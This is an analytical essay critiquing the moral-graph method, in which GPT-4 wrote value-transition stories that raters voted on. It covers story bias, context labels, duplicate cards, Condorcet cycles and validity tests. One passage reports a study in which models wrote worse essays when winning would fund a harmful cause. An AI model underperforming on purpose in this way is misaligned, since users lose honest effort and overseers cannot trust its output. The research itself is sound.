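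None of these models was ranking moral values, but Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) come closer to that task in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They gave five models pairs of short scenes, each violating a different moral principle, and measured the probability that the model would call one worse than the other. Each model faced twelve sets of 21 pairs, covering every pairing of seven principles. The sets varied in the severity of the violations and in which scene came first.

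In 36 of the 60 sets, the model's choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. Coin flips for 21 pairs would fit some ranking only 0.24% of the time. But the rankings were weak and unstable. Only 8 of the 60 sets fitted a ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. Swapping which scene came first changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases, and in one of them Grok's ranking almost completely reversed.

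Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues combined each model's twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to have a transitive ranking, but for at least three of them that ranking matched none of the individual sets. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options. This is a sensible way to find a model's overall preferences, but it may overstate how consistent its single answers are. As far as the paper describes, the software in the trial did not average anything before it wrote a story, so the unaveraged results are probably the better guide.

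In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue that such inconsistency isn't just noise. They had seven open-weight models compare every pair of 50 items in four tasks, including dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. One model chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete. In nearly all combinations of model and task, a single ranking with random errors couldn't explain the choices, even when they held the prompt and the order fixed. A mixture of several consistent rankings often predicted the choices better. On the car dilemmas, Gemma 4 31B effectively used one ranking and DeepSeek-R1 14B nearly five.

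If GPT-4 also switched between rankings, its proposals would have contained more cycles, and the raters would deserve more credit for the near-absence of cycles in the final graph. The evidence on newer models is mixed, so it doesn't settle whether GPT-4 did. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) fitted a single ranking to the choices of seven recent models and predicted 94% of held-out choices, and the models' choices passed its transitivity checks. But *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) found that no single scale could reproduce the amounts that models gave when asked, for example, what a person would pay for an item.

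Zhou and Ackerman's main result suggests another reason for caution. They told models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's essay or translation won a competition. When a model ranked the outcome highly, blind judges preferred the work written for it only 51% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. An explicit request for effort raised the figure to 77%. So a ranking that shows up in forced choices need not affect what a model writes, and GPT-4's preferences among values might have had little influence on the moves it proposed. To see how consistent the directions are, someone would have to run the story prompts themselves several times, with the cards in shuffled order.

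### What a story can do to a vote

GPT-4's proposals limited which arrows could appear in the graph. Its stories may also have affected how many of them passed, since a persuasive story can win a majority for a move that raters would otherwise have rejected. If every story won a majority, the graph would contain exactly the arrows GPT-4 proposed.

In August 2023 the Meaning Alignment Institute worried that the chatbot in the interview could "lead the witness" by offering people values cards that don't represent their true position. A one-sided story could similarly sway a rater's vote. As far as the paper describes, every rater read a story before voting, so the trial can't show how large this effect was.

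The discipline story may have only a small effect, because it is little more than 100 words long and can't be adapted to address a rater's doubts. But raters vote immediately after reading, before any effect can fade, and most of them probably have no settled opinion about whether curiosity supersedes discipline.

Even a modest effect would matter in close votes. Suppose 45% of raters would endorse a move without a story and 55% would with one. With 15 voters, the chance of a majority rises from 35% to 65%. A move that only 20% would endorse without a story would still almost always fail if the story raised that to 30%. Persuasion of this size would change which debatable arrows appear, but it wouldn't let GPT-4 add arbitrary arrows to the graph.

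The story also sets the facts, which may be a bigger problem than persuasion. A rater who reads that discipline exhausted the narrator and that curiosity led to hours of happy study can reasonably conclude that this narrator learned something. The same rater could reasonably conclude the same about the telescope builder's friend, who never finished anything before taking up a routine. The rater can give both answers without changing their mind about discipline and curiosity in general. But the software turns the first answer into a claim about the two values that covers every case where motivation is an issue, and a chatbot might then apply it to a ten-year-old who won't do his homework, even though the printed story doesn't mention a child.

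Klingefjord and colleagues see the influence of the stories partly as an advantage. They compare it to deliberative democracy, in which people hear each other's reasons before they vote, and report that 70.3% of participants felt they had learned something about other people's values. This is a fair defence of giving people reasons, but in a deliberation somebody can usually speak for the other side, while each transition story gives only the case for one move.

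The paper also acknowledges in its limitations that the method is "susceptible to model bias" because it relies on GPT-4 to produce plausible transitions, and that more work is needed to find out how far a convincing story can sway participants. It suggests that real transition stories from participants' conversations with the chatbot might eventually replace the generated ones.

Real stories would help with the selection problem, because people's lives don't all move in the direction that GPT-4 favours. For example, the participant behind the "Religious Adherence" card would have chosen an abortion as a student, but later matured in faith and stopped being pro-choice. Another participant might describe giving up a strict religious rule and learning to trust their own conscience. If raters judged both kinds of story, cycles could appear, and their absence would be stronger evidence of a shared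 idea of wisdom.

This would not fix everything. People mostly tell stories in which they come out wiser, and a sincere account can be as one-sided as an invented one. Getting enough stories would also be hard, since 500 participants might supply several for some pairs of values and none for most. And if a model rewrote the conversations as short stories, it would again have some influence on them.

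### Controls for the generator

The software could randomly choose which value comes first in each story and record the direction GPT-4 would have chosen. About half of the stories would then go in the opposite direction to GPT-4's choice, and researchers could compare how often raters accept each kind. With 100 pairs and 15 votes per pair, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.6 percentage points, or slightly more because each person votes three times. If raters accepted 75% of the moves that GPT-4 favoured and 30% of the others, they would clearly be judging direction themselves. If they accepted 60% of both, the original arrows would mostly reflect GPT-4's choices.

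The cycle count would be a poor outcome measure even here. If the arrows in the 28 proposed triangles pointed in random directions, about seven triangles would be cyclic. Raters who then accepted half of all stories at random would keep all three arrows in only one triangle out of eight. That would leave about 0.9 cycles, roughly the number in the published graph.

The two kinds of story would also have to be equally well written. Zhou and Ackerman found that models wrote worse when success would fund a harmful cause; blind judges preferred that work only 40.5% of the time. GPT-4 might likewise write a worse story for a move it would label a step backwards. Readers who don't see the values cards could rate how well the stories are written, and researchers could then compare stories with similar ratings.

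A second model could choose the directions and write stories for the same pairs. Comparing its choices with GPT-4's would take almost no effort, and the pairs where they differ would be the most useful to show to raters. If raters endorsed whichever direction their story supported, the arrow would depend on which model was used.

Agreement between two models would be harder to interpret, because a second commercial model may share GPT-4's ranking. In the averaged results of Wasson and colleagues, four models from four companies ranked the same principle first and the same one last. Human writers would be a more independent check, and they would need to write only 60 short stories to cover thirty pairs in both directions.

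Another group of raters could see just the two cards and the context, without a story, and say which value is wiser, or that neither is. With 30 pairs and 25 votes per pair, this would take 750 judgments, or 250 people making three each. If the majority agreed with the published arrow on most pairs, the stories could not be the source of the order. An even split would be harder to interpret, because it could mean that the stories had been swaying people or that two abstract lists are hard to compare, which is why the authors introduced stories.

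An intermediate version could help separate these explanations. Before the chain adds story details such as exhaustion or late-night astronomy, it produces a statement of the shared good and a sentence on what was clarified. Raters could see only those two sentences. If they endorsed the move about as often as raters who read the full story, the reasoning would probably explain the support. If they endorsed it only about as often as raters who saw the bare cards, the narrator's happy ending would be the more likely explanation.

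## Context labels that keep cycles apart

A language model wrote the context labels as well as the stories, and the labels affect which arrows can form a cycle. An arrow means only that one value is wiser than another in the labelled context. If curiosity is wiser than discipline "when motivation is an issue", it isn't necessarily wiser when a child is running towards a road. Three arrows that would form a cycle under one label can therefore be consistent if each has a different label.

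Here is an example with the three parenting values. The first row comes from the trial, and the other two are invented.

| Context | Less wise | Wiser |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When motivation is an issue | Discipline | Curiosity |
| When parent and child keep arguing | Curiosity | Healthy family environment |
| When the child needs limits | Healthy family environment | Discipline |

Each context contains only one arrow, so no context contains a cycle. Without the labels, the arrows form a cycle from discipline to curiosity to family and back to discipline.

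A sensible parent could accept all three rows, so the merged cycle would be a false alarm. But suppose the labels had been "when motivation is an issue", "when a child lacks motivation" and "when the user asks how to motivate a child". The raters' judgments would then form a cycle about the same situation, yet a program that counts cycles within contexts would still find none because the labels differ.

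### How many triangles the labels break up

Suppose the arrows are spread at random over k equally common contexts. Whatever context the first arrow of a compared triangle has, the second has the same one with probability 1/k, and so does the third. The chance that all three lie in one context is therefore

1/k × 1/k = 1/k²

With five contexts, the chance that all three arrows in a cycle share a context is 4%, so a count within contexts would leave out 96% of the places where a cycle of three could appear. For a cycle of four arrows, the chance is 1/k³, where k is the number of contexts, or 0.8%.

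This matters most for the layout with 17 tight groups of values and 28 compared triangles. It was the only layout considered earlier in which the low cycle count was strong evidence against coin flips. The table repeats the comparison between coin flips and a shared scale with 4% of arrows wrong, for different numbers of contexts.

| Contexts | Chance that a triangle lies in one context | Such triangles, out of 28 | Cyclic ones, coin flips | Likelihood ratio |
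| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100% | 28 | 7.1 | about 100 |
| 2 | 25% | 7.1 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 3 | 11% | 3.1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 4% | 1.1 | 0.3 | 1.03 |

Two contexts are enough to remove nearly all of the evidence.

Real labels would probably break up fewer triangles than this, because they are neither equally common nor random. If a share pᵢ of the arrows has context i, the chance that a triangle lies in one context is Σpᵢ³. With five contexts, one covering 60% of the arrows and the others 10% each, that chance is 22%. Labels probably also follow themes. If every story in a group about motivating children has the motivation label, the labels break up no triangles in that group. The Meaning Alignment Institute's October 2023 report also describes arrows as holding "within a set of contexts". If each arrow held in two of five contexts chosen at random, 31% of triangles would have a context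 in common. So 1/k² is probably too low, though even 22% would leave only about six of the 28 triangles.

Separate contexts also limit the method itself. Klingefjord and colleagues run PageRank separately for each context, so an indirect vote can pass from one arrow to the next only if both arrows share a context. With random labels, one in k two-step chains meets this condition. Labels that make cycles rare therefore make indirect votes rare too. Klingefjord and colleagues count those votes among the main advantages of a moral graph over ordinary voting.

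### Where the labels came from

In its August 2023 plan, the Meaning Alignment Institute tied each arrow to a prompt, the whole question a user had put to ChatGPT, rather than to a label. By October the institute was using short labels such as "when the user has a decision to make". A language model generated these from each case, and raters saw them when they voted.

Klingefjord and colleagues describe contexts inconsistently in their 2024 paper. They formally define contexts as short strings that a language model generates from the scenarios, but later write that in their experiments "the context is simply the prompt". Taken literally, this would mean the trial had only three contexts, one per scenario. Most triangles would then probably each lie within a single context, because the software compared values with similar themes, so the labels would have hidden very few cycles.

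The examples suggest that the contexts are the label strings. The story about discipline and curiosity is labelled "When motivation is an issue", and the paper shows winning values for two different contexts in each scenario, which makes at least six contexts unless the scenarios shared some labels. Neither publication gives the total.

Showing raters the label helped, because they could reject a story whose label made no sense. But they cast a single vote on the story and label together, and as far as the paper describes, nobody asked them whether their answer would change in another context. So if the graph has an arrow in one context but not in a second, the most likely reason is that nobody asked raters about the second.

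The model may also have chosen labels that suited the moves. A lack of motivation suits a move towards curiosity, but a model asked to make the reverse move plausible might have set it before an exam. If so, the arrows of a potential cycle would tend to have different labels, and the share of triangles within one context could be even lower than 1/k². The paper doesn't explain how the software chose a label for each pair of values, so this is only a possibility.

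Near-duplicate labels are a more ordinary problem. The paper's example of a context is "When advising someone in distress", while the October report has "when the user is in distress". If both were in the graph, a program comparing exact text would treat them as two contexts. The paper has a detailed rule for merging duplicate cards but mentions none for labels.

The labels can also fail to separate the arrows of a cycle when a chatbot uses the graph. In a demonstration conversation about a child who hates taking Ritalin, GPT-4 generated context strings and matched them to the labels on the arrows. One conversation can match several labels. The ten-year-old who won't do his homework may be unmotivated, at odds with his parents and in need of limits at the same time. All three arrows in the example would then apply, and each of the three values would count as wiser in one of the matching contexts.

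Klingefjord and colleagues see no conflict here. They argue that different branches of the graph "mutually support each other" because the context changes during a conversation, as when a user who came for advice begins to panic. This is convincing when one context follows another, but when contexts hold at the same time, something other than the arrows has to determine which value comes first.

### Whether the reported cycle crossed contexts

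The paper doesn't say whether the search for cycles covered the whole graph or each context separately. If it covered the whole graph and still found only one cycle, the labels didn't hide any cycles and this objection fails. If it covered each context separately, it could have missed any number of cycles that span contexts.

The authors ignored the cycle's edges when they aggregated the graph, which suggests that the cycle lay within one context. They aggregate by context, so a cycle whose edges lay in different contexts would have caused no trouble, and they would have had no obvious reason to drop its edges. They may also have searched for cycles within each context. But a search across the whole graph could have found the same cycle, and the phrase "a coherent graph with only one small cycle" seems to describe the whole graph, so the evidence is too weak to settle how they searched.

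Anyone with the institute's data export should be able to settle this easily by counting the cycles with and without the context labels, because the paper defines each entry in a moral graph as a context and two values cards.

### Duplicate cards have the same effect

Arrows can also fail to form a cycle because one value appears on two cards. Suppose the pool contains "Inspiring Discipline" and a near-copy, "Building Self-Discipline". If the arrow to curiosity starts at one card and the arrow from family ends at the other, the cycle becomes a chain of four cards that doesn't return to its start.

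Duplicate cards are more likely than labels to keep a cycle from closing. If each of the three values in a triangle has two interchangeable cards, and each end of an arrow attaches to one of them at random, the triangle closes only when the two arrows at every value attach to the same card. The probability of that is (1/2)³, or one in eight.

Merging too many cards, by contrast, can create cycles. The paper's three versions of honesty have cards called "Epistemic Humility", "Honest Exchange" and "Embodied Authenticity". Suppose raters judged the first wiser than the second and the second wiser than the third. If the software had merged the first and third into one card, that card would have ranked both above and below the second, forming a cycle of two.

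The rule for duplicates therefore influences the cycle count. Besides the main test, that both cards direct attention to exactly the same things, Klingefjord and colleagues set three more conditions for merging them:

- A person who wrote one card would feel that the other fully captures what they care about.
- The cards have roughly the same level of detail.
- The people who wrote them would regard any remaining difference as an oversight and agree to correct both cards.

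This rule is stricter than the August plan, which counted two cards as the same value if they would lead to the same choices in the same situation. Two people can make the same choice while attending to different things, so the later rule treats more cards as separate values, which tends to lower the number of cycles.

The software still merged a lot of cards. About 485 participants ended up with a card and the graph has 85 cards, so each one represents nearly six people on average. In the survey, 95% felt well represented by their merged card, which suggests the software didn't merge too much, since people would notice a card that no longer fitted them. This result is weak evidence about whether duplicates remain, because a participant who is happy with one card has no reason to look for another like it.

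### Describing a cycle away

Philosophers who study rational choice know this problem. John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) discusses the view that no preference is irrational on its own, but that some combinations are, including intransitive ones.

*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) sets out in detail Broome's best-known example, the case of Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because turning down the mountains to sit at home would be cowardly. He has a respectable reason for each preference, but together they form a cycle.

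The usual way to remove the cycle is to describe the options more finely. If "staying at home" is split into two options, one cowardly and one not, Maurice's preferences no longer form a cycle. From best to worst, he ranks home without cowardice, Rome, mountaineering, and home as a coward.

Broome noticed that this repair works for any cycle. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, replacing A with "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" turns the preferences into an order. Filipović applies the repair to an investor named Herb, who cares only about returns but prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen, and Volkswagen to Fiat. If "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" may count as a separate investment, Herb's preferences are consistent too. Transitivity therefore rules out nothing unless something limits what counts as a different option.

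The equivalent of Herb's trick in a moral graph is to give every arrow its own context label. Each context would then contain only one arrow and so no cycle, even if raters had answered by tossing coins.

Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is such a difference, because it makes staying at home worse. Under a corresponding rule for labels, two contexts would count as different only if the difference could reasonably change which value is wiser. A bored child and a child in danger would then be different contexts, while "when a child lacks motivation" and "when motivation is an issue" would count as the same one.

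Filipović objects that Broome's limit is circular. Suppose Maurice's reason is instead that he would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. Whether feeling silly creates a new option depends on whether it makes staying at home worse, but we can't know that without already knowing whether Maurice can reasonably treat the two evenings differently. The objection seems less damaging for context labels, because researchers can ask raters to judge the same two values in both contexts instead of having to settle the matter by reflection.

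Filipović's own solution is to describe options coarsely. On this view, staying at home is the same option whatever Maurice turned down, and rationality doesn't require transitivity in every domain. For a moral graph, this would mean keeping the three original questions as the only contexts, counting every cycle, and accepting that some cycles reflect good judgment. Labels would no longer hide cycles, but the Meaning Alignment Institute could no longer treat a cycle as a sign of group conflict, and it would need another way to choose a winner wherever a reasonable cycle appeared.

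### Do values depend on context?

Klingefjord and colleagues defend the labels because they think values depend on context. They argue that averaging the values of someone in a city and someone in a small town, or of a single person and someone with a family of twelve, would throw away what each has learned about their own circumstances. On this view, a cycle that appears when someone merges the labels is a product of the merging, and leaving it out is correct.

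This is a good argument for having labels, and the parenting example supports it. But it gives weaker support for treating few cycles as evidence of a shared idea of wisdom, because arbitrary labels would remove cycles just as well as meaningful ones.

The trial offers some evidence on how much context matters, because the screen on which participants marked the values they thought wise mixed cards from all three scenarios. They chose cards from their own scenario 38.2% of the time and cards from the other two 38.3% of the time. Parents were as likely to choose a value articulated for a question about abortion or the Capitol riot as one articulated for parenting.

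Klingefjord and colleagues take this as evidence that the values generalise. If they are right, whether a value is wise depends less on context. The ranking of values could still depend on it, because a parent may approve of both discipline and curiosity in two situations but rank them differently in each. So the result doesn't contradict the defence of labels, but there is some tension between them. The more easily values generalise between an abortion and a homework problem, the less reason there is to expect their ranking to change between two contexts within the homework problem.

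The other explanation is that participants approved cards without much regard to the question. An approval rate of 38% is a little over two cards on a screen of six. People who picked two or three pleasant-sounding cards each time would produce equal rates for every scenario.

The selection of cards makes the result still harder to interpret. The software took the 12 cards with the best approval rates and the 12 newest, ranked them by similarity to the participant's own value, and showed the top six. Participants therefore saw a card from another scenario only if it resembled what they had just said about their own scenario. Equal approval of such cards is much less surprising than equal approval of randomly chosen cards would be.

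The existing votes could help distinguish between these explanations. If participants chose indiscriminately, approval rates would differ between cards only by chance. If values apply across contexts, some cards should do well in all three scenarios and others badly in all three. A new trial could also add a few cards that fit only one question, such as a card about checking historical sources, and test whether people considering an abortion question also approve of them 38% of the time.

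### Testing the labels

Researchers could set the contexts before anyone votes. They might write four for each scenario and ask people who haven't seen the graph's arrows to sort sample conversations into them. If people can't reliably tell two contexts apart, the researchers should merge them. This would prevent near-duplicate labels and stop a model from fitting a label to each move.

The most informative control is to ask about the same pair of values under swapped labels. Suppose 80% of raters judge curiosity wiser than discipline when motivation is an issue. If only 30% do when the child needs limits, the two contexts should have separate labels. If 80% do in both, this pair gives no reason to separate them. Raters should see stories in both directions side by side, because those who say yes to any story would also give the same answer under every label.

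In the parenting example, three pairs and three contexts make nine possible comparisons, but the graph contains only three of them. Collecting 25 votes on each of the nine would take 225 judgments, or 75 participants making three each. The results would strongly support the defence of context if each context had a clear order of its own and the orders differed. If the same cycle appeared in all three contexts, there would be a real inconsistency that was hidden when each comparison had a different label.

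An easier check needs only the existing graph. It starts with every label separate, merges the two most similar, counts the cycles, and repeats until one label is left. People who can't see the arrows should decide which labels are similar. Any pairs of values with arrows in opposite directions under different labels are worth counting separately, since they are the most direct sign that the order depends on context.

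If the fully merged graph still has only one cycle, the labels can't explain the published result, although it might still be due to how few pairs were compared. If the merged graph has many cycles, the next step is to shuffle the labels among the arrows and count the cycles within contexts again. Suppose the merged graph had ten separate cyclic triangles. If each arrow were randomly assigned one of five equally common contexts, 0.4 of the triangles would remain on average, and none would remain about two-thirds of the time. A fall from ten cycles to none would therefore be weak evidence that the labels correspond to real differences between situations. Only the swapped-label votes could provide better evidence.

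## Orderly majorities without agreement about wisdom

Suppose the moral graph passed every check so far: raters saw stories in both directions and compared plenty of triangles, the labels matched real differences between situations, and the graph still had almost no cycles. Its order would then come from the raters, but majorities can be orderly even when the people behind them disagree deeply.

Suppose 60% of raters rank three values, from least to most wise, as discipline, curiosity and a healthy family environment, while the other 40% rank them in reverse. A 60% majority then decides every pair in line with the first ranking. The graph has three arrows, no cycle and a clear winner, a healthy family environment, even though 40% of raters consider it the least wise of the three.

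### What a majority can hide

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet described the opposite case, in which every person has a consistent ranking but the majorities form a cycle:

| Rater | Least wise | Middle | Wisest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Discipline | Curiosity | Family |
| 2 | Curiosity | Family | Discipline |
| 3 | Family | Discipline | Curiosity |

Two of the three raters judge curiosity wiser than discipline, two judge family wiser than curiosity, and two judge discipline wiser than family.

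People in a population with a cycle can agree slightly more than people in one without. In a large population split evenly between these three rankings, which produce the cycle, two randomly chosen people agree about a given pair 56% of the time. In the 60–40 population, which has no cycle, they agree 52% of the time.

The trial's votes count against a 60–40 split across the whole graph. With such a split, about six of the 15 raters for each pair would have chosen the opposite direction, yet the Meaning Alignment Institute removed only 2 of 71 edges for disagreement about direction. Some objectors may have answered "unrelated", though, which isn't a vote for the reverse. A smaller minority would be much harder to notice. If 20% of raters held the reverse ranking, they would win a majority of 15 on only 0.4% of pairs, and the graph would have practically no cycles even though 100 of the 500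 participants would think the correct order was the reverse of the one shown.

With four values, the graph can even show an order that no rater holds. Suppose the graph ranks the values A, B, C, D from wisest to least wise, but a third of raters would swap A and B, another third B and C, and the rest C and D. Each neighbouring pair still has a two-thirds majority, and everyone agrees about the other pairs. The disagreement is mild, since each rater's order is only one swap away from the graph's.

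Each participant judged three stories, so the existing votes might reveal an opposing camp. If 20% of raters held the reverse ranking, about 100 people would reject all three moves. If everyone shared one ranking and got 20% of their answers wrong by accident, only about four would. The totals for each arrow would be the same in both cases. Some people may reject every story for other reasons, so it would help to know whether the dissenters share a religion, political party or stage of life.

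### Agreeing about the line but not the ranking

Disagreement never produces majority cycles when people's preferences are *single-peaked*. This means that everyone arranges the options along the same line, has a favourite, and likes the other options less the further they are from that favourite in either direction.

Parents might place the three values on a line from following the child to directing the child, with curiosity at one end, family in the middle and discipline at the other end. Suppose 35% favour curiosity, 25% family and 40% discipline. Family beats curiosity by 65 to 35, because people who favour discipline prefer family to curiosity. It beats discipline by 60 to 40, because people who favour curiosity prefer family to discipline. Since family beats both other values, the three can't form a cycle, even though only 25% of parents put family first.

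The argument works for any line and any odd number of raters. If we order the raters by where their favourites lie, the middle rater's favourite beats every other value. The middle rater and everyone further right prefer it to any value on its left, and together they are a majority. The same holds on the other side. Preferences stay single-peaked when we drop options, so among any three values, one beats the other two. This rules out cycles of three and, when every pair is compared, longer cycles too.

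List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, distinguish *substantive agreement*, where people make the same choice, from *meta-agreement*, where they see the choice in terms of the same dimension. For example, people may all place coal, natural gas and wind power on a scale from cheap and dirty to expensive and clean, but disagree about which to build.

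Raters with only meta-agreement would share a way of thinking about parenting but not a view of which values are wiser. The "wisdom gradient" that the Meaning Alignment Institute hoped to find requires agreement about how the values rank in wisdom.

Single-peaked preferences would also produce the kind of winner that Klingefjord and colleagues wanted to avoid. They reject averages, medians and "bridging" values because these would select "the fat middle of wisdom, rather than the forward edge". But when preferences are single-peaked, the value that beats all the others is the middle rater's favourite. The Republicans and Democrats who both ranked a third value above their own are some evidence against this reading, since people with single-peaked preferences don't rank a compromise above their favourite.

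### What discussion changes

Discussion seems to move people towards a common line. List and colleagues tested this with nine Deliberative Polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced briefing materials, spends a weekend discussing an issue in small groups and puts questions to experts. They measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line, before and after. As a measure of substantive agreement, they used an index that equals the chance that two randomly drawn participants have the same first choice. Here are three of the 13 issues:

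| Issue | Rankings that fit one line | Chance of the same first choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity policy at WTU, a Texas utility | 37% → 50% | 54% → 28% |
| Sharing tax revenue around New Haven | 52% → 80% | 32% → 31% |
| Australia's head of state | 83% → 78% | 39% → 47% |

Across all 13 issues, the share of rankings that fitted one line rose by 10 percentage points on average, which means participants agreed more about what the question was. On nine of those issues, however, they agreed less about the answer. On the ten issues with enough knowledge questions, the share fitting one line rose by 15 points among people who knew more at the end and by 5 points among the rest, which suggests that learning contributed.

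The average rise was 13 points on the ten less prominent issues and about zero on the three most prominent ones. Abortion and the Capitol riot are very prominent issues, and participants in the moral graph trial read short one-sided stories instead of talking to each other. So the trial probably did little to put people on a common line, though they may already have shared one before it.

### How rare majority cycles are

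Majority cycles are fairly rare even if everyone ranks the options at random. *Probabilistic Aspects of Voting, Intransitivity and Manipulation* (2020) gives a formula for three options. Write each of the three majority verdicts as +1 or −1, so that the verdicts form a cycle exactly when all three are equal. Then

P(cycle) = ¼ (1 + 3E[m₁m₂])

where E[m₁m₂] is the average product of two verdicts. If a coin flip decides each pair, the average product is zero and the chance of a cycle is 25%. But a rater with a consistent ranking can't support all three arrows of a cycle, which makes the verdicts slightly more likely to differ. With many raters, the average product is about −0.22 and the chance of a cycle falls to 8.8%. Consistency within each person thus removes almost two-thirds of the cycles, without any agreement between people.

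This works only if the same people judge all three pairs. In the trial, mostly different people judged each pair, so evenly divided opinion would have produced cycles at close to the coin-flip rate.

The risk grows with the number of options. According to *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015), in one simulation with 15 voters and a common model of political preferences, some option beat every other 98% of the time when there were three options, but 59% of the time when there were 50. The paper also cites a review of 37 empirical studies, which concluded that Condorcet's paradox is probably not widespread.

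Polarisation doesn't seem to cause cycles either. In *Candidate Moderation Under Instant Runoff and Condorcet Voting*, McCune, Jones and colleagues (2026) simulated elections using survey data on how liberal or conservative Americans are. In some simulations, they moved voters from the middle into the liberal and conservative camps. More than 99% of the elections had a candidate who beat every other candidate head-to-head. Placing voters along one line largely guaranteed this result, but real elections look similar.

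Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, used surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries, in which people rated how much they liked each party or candidate. They turned the ratings into rankings and examined all 8,099 sets of three options. Only five sets, or 0.06%, were cyclic. One election, Peru's presidential vote in 2011, had no overall winner, and that result disappeared when they weighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups. In most elections, describing the ratings took two or three dimensions rather than a single line, but voters still generally preferred parties close to them ideologically, which was enough to prevent nearly all cycles.

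The closest case was the Dutch election of 2017. Among 938 respondents, the conservative VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368, and the centrist D66 beat the VVD by 342 to 327. *The Probability of Intransitivity in Dice and Close Elections* (2018) shows that near-ties like these make cycles more likely when rankings are random. But reversing both results would have taken many more people who ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 third. Only 50 respondents had that ranking, since few put the centrist party last.

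So orderly majorities are normal among people who disagree strongly. The lack of cycles in 59 countries doesn't show that their voters agree about who should govern.

The comparison with elections isn't perfect, because each respondent rated all the parties. If a separate panel of 15 had judged each pair of those Dutch parties, the results would have been close to coin flips. A moral graph built from separate panels is therefore likely to avoid cycles across many triangles of compared values only if most votes are lopsided. Few cycles would then be evidence of agreement about individual pairs, which the small number of contested edges already suggests.

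### Other qualities that raters could share

Raters could agree on nearly every arrow because they all respond to some quality other than wisdom:

- **Generality.** A broadly worded card can make a narrower one unnecessary simply by including it. This comes close to the paper's definition of "wiser", but a card about doing what is best for everyone would beat most others while giving a chatbot little guidance.
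- **Warmth.** Raters may prefer the value that would make someone kinder to live with.
- **Polish.** One card may have a clearer summary or a more vivid list.
- **Social approval.** Raters may choose the value they think most people admire, or the one they would like to be seen choosing.

Klingefjord and colleagues report one result about popularity. They looked for values from people with relevant experience, which for the abortion question meant women who had considered an abortion. These women expressed the value "Informed Autonomy" most often. As participants added more judgments, it rose towards the top of the PageRank ranking but slipped slightly in the ranking by direct votes.

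This might suggest that raters who called a value wiser were doing more than voting for a popular one. But PageRank also counts indirect votes, so it can differ from a simple count even if every judgment is about popularity. The result also concerns only one value.

Psychologists usually approach this problem by testing for two kinds of validity. *Convergent validity* means that different ways of measuring the same thing give similar results, as two thermometers in a room should. *Discriminant validity* means that measures of different things can be told apart. For example, we would doubt that a thermometer measured temperature if its readings always matched those of the barometer beside it.

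For the moral graph, researchers could extend the control in which raters see 30 pairs of cards without stories. One group would again say which card is wiser, and three other groups would each judge one other quality: which card is kinder, more popular or better written. A fifth group would also say which is wiser, to measure how closely two groups agree when they answer the same question. With 25 votes per pair, the five groups would need 3,750 judgments, or 1,250 people making three each.

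The table shows two invented outcomes. Each entry is the number of pairs, out of 30, on which a measure agrees with the first "wiser" group. Unrelated answers would agree on about 15.

| Measure | Wisdom stands apart | One general impression |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Wiser", second group | 27 | 27 |
| Published arrows, from stories | 25 | 25 |
| "Kinder" | 18 | 26 |
| "More popular" | 17 | 26 |
| "Better written" | 15 | 25 |

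The first two rows test convergent validity, and both outcomes pass. Only the last three rows distinguish the two outcomes. Counting cycles would not help, because all the rankings could be free of cycles.

The right-hand column wouldn't prove that "wiser" just means "kinder", because wise values may well be kind, popular and easy to describe. Pairs are most useful when the qualities are likely to conflict, such as telling a friend an unwelcome truth and comforting them. A small pilot could find such pairs before the main test.

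An experiment would be an even better way to test the effect of writing quality. An editor could improve the prose of the losing card in each pair without changing what it tells a person to attend to. If support for the winning card then fell from 80% to 50%, much of the arrow's original support would have come from the wording.

### What people mean by "wise"

Nobody seems to have run this test on values cards, but one large study compared ratings of wisdom with ratings of related qualities. Rudnev, Barrett and colleagues surveyed around 2,700 people between 2019 and 2021 for *Dimensions of wisdom perception across twelve countries on five continents* (2024). Participants judged ten people: themselves, a scientist, a doctor, a teacher, a politician, a religious person, a fair person and people aged 12, 45 and 75.

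Participants were asked to imagine ten people facing a difficult choice with no clear right answer. Each participant compared one of the ten with the other nine on 19 characteristics, such as thinking logically or caring about others' feelings. Participants then rated how wise, knowledgeable and understanding each person was.

The researchers found that two dimensions described the comparisons well. *Reflective orientation* covers thinking logically and in several ways, controlling emotions and applying past experience. *Socio-emotional awareness* covers care for others' feelings, attention to their perspectives and the humility to recognise that one might be wrong. Both dimensions appeared in all eight cultural regions, though the characteristics in each varied somewhat by region.

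This makes it more plausible that raters of the moral graph also shared some idea of wisdom. The evidence is indirect, though, because participants judged people instead of values. The samples were also not representative, and the American and Canadian participants were university students.

The study also shows how hard it can be to separate wisdom from its neighbours:

| Rating | Correlation with reflective orientation | Correlation with socio-emotional awareness |
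| --- | --- | --- |
| Wise | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Knowledgeable | 0.50 | 0.21 |
| Understanding | 0.43 | 0.33 |

On these two dimensions, "wise" looks almost the same as "knowledgeable". The dimensions correlated at 0.69, which Rudnev and colleagues link to a halo effect, where a good overall impression of someone raises every specific judgment about them. The same effect could make an attractive values card seem wiser, kinder and better written.

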